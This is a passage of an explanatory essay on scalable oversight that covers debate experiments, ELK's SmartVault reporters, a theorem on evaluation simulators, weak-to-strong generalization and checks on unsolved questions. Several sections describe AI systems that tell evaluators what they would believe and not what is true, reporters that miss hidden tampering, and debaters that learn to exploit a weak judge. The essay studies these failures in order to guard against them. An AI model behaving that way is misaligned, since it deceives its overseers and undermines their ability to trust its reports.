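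The theorem assumes that debaters can find the faulty step in an argument. A losing chess player faces a similar task, because the player can be sure that a better move existed earlier only by finding it. Later theorists have changed the rules of debate to reduce this demand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 protocol in which one model breaks the argument into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true, which removes the need to find the single faulty step.

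### What happens when people and models judge debates

Many experiments give debaters more knowledge than the judge by letting only the debaters read a long story. The judge then chooses between two answers to a question about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared human debates with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and compared the judges' accuracy with that of judges who had neither the story nor a debate.

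In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested a different kind of gap, in which the judges had no text hidden from them but knew little about the subject. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

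| Judges | What they lacked | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| People, in Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% with no help | 88% |
| Language models, in Khan and colleagues | The story | 48% with no help | 76% |
| People, in Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 41.3% before the debate | 57.6% |
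| GPT-5.2, in Carro and colleagues | Some general ability | 84.9% before the debate | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Carro and colleagues | Some general ability | 85.3% before the debate | 78.9% |

The gains with hidden stories are large, perhaps partly because a debater can quote the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge could see which quotations a program had verified against the text. A judge with such direct evidence is in a better position than one who has to weigh two unfamiliar arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly criticizes the hidden text as an artificial barrier, and argues that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for them to reason through. It also cites work in which judges who could see the reference material sometimes did worse with a debate than when they answered directly.

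Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this advantage appears when advisers defend the wrong answer half the time, and that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. If the adviser were nearly always honest, a judge could do very well just by agreeing.

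In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the single-adviser group, so it had more errors to correct, and it finished only nine points above.

When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting by panels of people helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

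Language models benefited less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not quite significantly. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority that started with the wrong one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which suggests that variety among judges matters in discussion as it does in a vote.

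*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four success rates fell as the stronger system improved.

Training on debates might make the debaters more honest or just better at winning. Carro and colleagues review one experiment in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, training by debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method that uses a model's feedback. They also cite a finding that, when no text is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If nobody can check the answer, an evaluator would need some other reason to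 think the debaters have this advantage.

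## Does success on checkable questions show anything about the rest?

A system's success on questions people can check is one reason to trust it on questions nobody can check, but this inference depends on further assumptions. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. People can check 600 of the answers and find that 540 are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated on those 600. Without further assumptions, the other 400 answers might all be wrong or all be right, so the overall success rate lies between 54% and 94%. The width of this range always equals the share of answers that nobody has checked, which here is 40 percentage points.

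The usual way to narrow the range of possible success rates is to assume that the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones in whatever causes errors. This is safe if the evaluator chose the 600 checked questions at random. The success rate on the other 400 would then be 90%, plus or minus about 4 points with 95% confidence. But the questions people can check aren't a random sample. Some are checkable because they are shorter, older or better documented, and any of these might affect how often the system goes wrong.

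An evaluator can adjust for known differences between checked and unchecked questions. Suppose the system got 490 of the 500 easy checked questions right and 50 of the 100 hard ones. Of the 400 unchecked questions, 100 are easy and 300 are hard. If the system does equally well on checked and unchecked questions of the same difficulty, it got about 98 + 150 = 248 of the 400 right. That is 62%, far below its stated 90%. The adjustment still fails if some cause of error occurs only among the unchecked questions.

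### Two reporters with the same score

The SmartVault example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* includes such a cause. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the vault's developers train the reporter on cases in which a weak AI runs the machinery. People can follow everything this AI does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice.

The two kinds of reporter reach their answers differently. The vault's AI might represent what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the AI's representation and works out which human description fits it. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude after seeing only the video and the list of actions.

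Suppose there are 600 cases that people can follow and 400 in which a stronger AI is in control. In 80 of the 400, somebody has taken the diamond and the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

| Reporter | Right on the 600 cases people can follow | Right on the other 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 600 | 400 |
| Human simulator | 600 | 320 |

Another 10,000 cases with the weak AI wouldn't distinguish the two reporters, because the human simulator's errors all fall on the cases where people most need help.

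Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy cases would produce the direct translator, since the AI has already worked out what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But it isn't obvious that training would produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. An evaluator with a particular system also needs to know how likely that failure is.

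### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues state this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a system's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how chance events, the system's decisions and its rewards affect one another. A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it and latent for everyone else. In their weather example, the program and its developers both see the station's measurements. Sunshine is latent for both, but they can make inferences about it because it affects the measurements. The developers can use the measurements to reward correct answers about rainfall, but for sunshine they can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

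The theorem uses three definitions:

- An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. A program that gives sun 40%, fog 35% and rain 25% answers honestly if it says "sun".
- A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change of circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge.
- An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The human simulator is one example, but the evaluator could also be a program.

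Friedl and colleagues first prove that if a system has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem to produce honesty.

Their other results concern evaluators who make mistakes. Suppose the developers assume that every warm, dry day is sunny, and the training data include days when smoke from forest fires hid the sun. The program could detect the smoke because the temperature rose unusually slowly in the morning, but it would get a lower score for reporting it. When an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

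Now suppose there were no fires during training, so the developers' assumption was always right. The main theorem covers this case, and the argument is short:

1. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always true.
2. A system that reports what is most probably true and one that reports what the evaluator would believe therefore give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. The training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that it may produce any of them.
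4. It may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.
5. In some circumstances outside training, such as a smoky day, the evaluator is wrong. The evaluation simulator then answers "sunny" even if its own model makes smoke more likely.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the premise of indifference, and it shows only that a bad result is possible. The same argument would show that a program trained on labelled photographs of cats may have learned to recognise whatever the labellers would call a cat, including foxes they mistake for cats. Few people worry about this, because labellers rarely make that mistake. The theorem is still useful because it shows that anyone defending a training method must give a reason to think the method favours honest systems over evaluation simulators.

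Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, an honest answer is hard even to define, because the question might not refer to anything in the system's model.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers training methods that depend only on what a system does. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on methods that also use the system's activations, which could reward the system for reporting what it represents. Such a method would need a probe that picks out the system's beliefs rather than, say, its representation of what scientists accept.

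Training methods also tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and many researchers expect them to favour simple ones. It is unclear whether this helps honesty. A human simulator needs a detailed model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs a way to convert the AI's representation into human terms. If the AI is much more sophisticated than a person, the translation could be more complicated than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of making training favour the direct translator and argued that none was sufficient.

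*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it which quality applies, in the hope that it will learn how answers change as the evaluator improves and can then answer as if for an ideal one. In the vault example, the developers might train with evaluators who have one camera, then three, then ten. The idea is sensible, but the model could instead learn to predict what a person with twenty cameras would believe, and a clever enough thief might fool all twenty.

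### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can study how training generalises by withholding answers that they already know. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong language models using only labels from weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors of a more capable AI. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 did considerably better than its teacher, a model at the level of GPT-2. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

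PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0.

Theorists have proposed several reasons why a student might not copy its teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one theory in which the student cannot fit those mistakes, and another in which the student's gain is related to how far it departs from its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* adds theories in which training stops before the student fully absorbs the errors.

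These explanations suggest that whether a student learns its teacher's mistakes depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of arithmetic problems at random. The student can't learn a rule that predicts the errors, but it can still learn arithmetic. If the teacher instead marks every long solution as correct, the student can easily learn that rule. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction, and allow that an evaluator whose mistakes are random may still reward honesty. People's mistakes about a well-hidden theft are systematic, because they believe the diamond is safe every time.

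Weak teachers are also less useful on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted ones to train a stronger model. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the strong model ended up less accurate than its teacher.

The proposed remedy uses several weak teachers. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then trains on the full set while learning how much weight to give each teacher. On unfamiliar material, this method beat the others by more than 30%, and the student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, although it had no labels showing which one was best. The method doesn't protect against a mistake that all the teachers share, because the student would learn that mistake first.

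### From easy questions to hard ones

Other experiments use correct labels but train only on easy questions. Their results depend on how the hard questions differ from the easy ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every method of training on simpler problems also improved results on more complex problems of the same form. When the procedure stayed the same but the representation of the problem changed, the gains were close to zero or negative.

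The training material matters too. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Models trained only on answers did much worse on larger grids and with more boxes, while models also trained on the reasoning steps did better.

Earlier studies disagreed about how well training on easy questions works, partly because they measured difficulty in different ways. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured it from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a formula from educational testing:

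P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3.

They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than they had with no extra training. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

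Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. Questions from each school grade were spread roughly evenly across the ten levels. In one set of maths problems, those that needed more steps were harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another there was almost no relationship (−0.08). This is a problem for the adjustment at the start of this section, which relied on somebody sorting the unchecked questions into easy and hard. The formula can't sort them either, because it requires data on which models answered each question correctly.

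These experiments show how far a skill carries over to harder problems. They give much less evidence about honesty, because the researchers had correct labels for the easy questions and an answer key for the hard ones. None of them tests a case like the stolen diamond, where the people who mark the answers are deceived.

An evaluator may only want to predict which answers are right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained models to do this using records of which past answers had been right. They found that a model had little advantage in predicting whether its own answers would be right. Llama3-70B predicted this about itself with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted it about Llama3-70B with 78.2% accuracy. A small model trained on the records of eight others made good predictions even for models whose records it had never seen.

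It did less well on a new set of questions, though it still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a predictor trained on that set. To match that predictor's calibration, it needed labels for about 5% of the new set, or roughly 700 answers. Nobody can supply such labels for questions that can't be checked. A record on checkable questions may therefore be a better guide to which of a system's other answers are more likely to be right than to how likely they are to be right.

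### Questions that nobody had answered

A more direct approach is to ask a system questions whose answers nobody knows and then try to check its responses. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. Language models then removed questions that seemed unclear, too easy or impossible to answer objectively, and human reviewers chose the final 500 from the remaining 7,685.

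Experts couldn't check every answer, so Nie and colleagues built an automatic validator to screen them. It first inferred a question from the answer and compared it with the actual question. It then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass every stage.

The validator passed at least one model's answer for 144 of the 500 questions. Human reviewers, some of whom had posted the questions, were able to check answers to 91 of these. They accepted an answer to only 10. Many of the rejected answers cited publications that don't exist, which the validator had not detected.

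The same kind of bounds apply here as for the 1,000 questions. Seven models together produced 193 answers that passed. The reviewers checked 106 and accepted 11, so between 6% and 51% of the 193 are right, depending on how many of the 87 unchecked answers are right. The unchecked answers may well be better than the checked ones because, as Nie and colleagues point out, it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

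They had tested the validator on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 31% of the answers that passed were right. (The best version reached 40%, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers.) If 31% of the 193 answers were right, that would be about 60. Since 10% of the 106 checked answers were right, 49 of the 87 unchecked ones, or 56%, would have to be right. That difference seems too large to be explained by how the reviewers chose what to check.

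A simpler explanation is that this version of the validator is just as good at judging unsolved questions, but fewer of the answers it receives are right. The published rates imply that it passed 22 of 64 right answers and 49 of 432 wrong ones.

| Right answers among 1,000 submitted | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130, about as in the exam | 45 | 99 | 31% |
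| 20 | 7 | 111 | 6% |

The validator's error rates can be the same on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones, but if the system answers fewer of the uncheckable questions correctly, an answer the validator approves can be much less likely to be correct. Doctors meet the same problem when they use a test developed on hospital patients to screen apparently healthy people, because fewer of them have the disease.

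The error rates may not carry over either, because a judge that marks well with an answer key may mark badly without one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had language models mark 4,530 answers about experimental solar cells, with correct answers calculated from a database of 45,441 records. When the judges were not given the correct answers, the strongest accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller judges accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. Giving the strongest judge relevant passages of evidence barely improved its marking.

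UQ has made little visible progress since 2025. By June 2026, its *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models and still only ten solved questions. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but the page listed no verified answer from it. Its answers may have been wrong, or nobody may have checked them.

The list is also a poor guide to what current systems can do, because it includes none of the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page on open problems reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made highly significant contributions to research mathematics without human help. Epoch collects open problems partly to provide a "denominator", meaning the number of problems a system has tried. A report that a system has solved 20 open problems means little unless readers know whether it tried 25 or 2,000.

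### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers become checkable later. By the summer of 1846, astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, and had calculated its position. That September, Johann Galle used a telescope to find Neptune about one degree from the calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of a latent variable that became observable.

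The successful prediction of Neptune's position made astronomers more confident in similar calculations. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the prediction, later proposed that irregularities in Mercury's orbit were caused by a planet closer to the Sun, which he called Vulcan. No such planet exists, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity is slightly inaccurate so close to the Sun. This inaccuracy hardly affected the calculations for Neptune, so their success did not reveal it.

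Forecasts give evaluators many chances to check a system, since they can record its answers before the outcome is known and score them afterwards. This has an advantage over asking people to mark the answers, because a system that only predicts what people believe will lose marks whenever events surprise them. Delayed checking can therefore distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator, as long as the truth eventually comes out. It can't do so if nobody ever discovers that the diamond in the vault is a fake.

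Evaluators can misjudge a system's calibration if they score only the forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a system gives each of 100 companies a 20% chance of going bankrupt within ten years, and four go bankrupt in the first two. Only those four forecasts have known outcomes, so an evaluator who scored them alone would see a 100% bankruptcy rate and conclude that 20% was much too low. But the system may be perfectly calibrated, because another 16 companies could go bankrupt in the remaining eight years. The evaluator can avoid this error by waiting the full ten years, or by asking the system at the start for a separate probability that each company will go bankrupt within two.

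A large number of forecasts may also provide less evidence than it seems to. If a system correctly predicts that each of 200 banks will survive a quiet year, the evaluator has learned how it performs in quiet years, but a financial crisis could make most of its next 200 forecasts wrong at once.

Accurate short-term forecasts don't guarantee accurate long-term ones. A system can predict Japan's population one year ahead very accurately, because most of the people who will be alive then are alive now. Its forecast for 2060 depends much more on birth rates and migration over several decades, which hardly affect a one-year forecast. By the time anyone can check the 2060 figure, the developers will probably have replaced the system many times.

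Some questions never resolve, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy. An evaluator could ask a system to predict the results of next year's experiments on lobsters, such as whether injured lobsters tend their wounds less after a dose of painkiller. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the system understands how lobsters behave, but they wouldn't settle whether lobsters feel pain.
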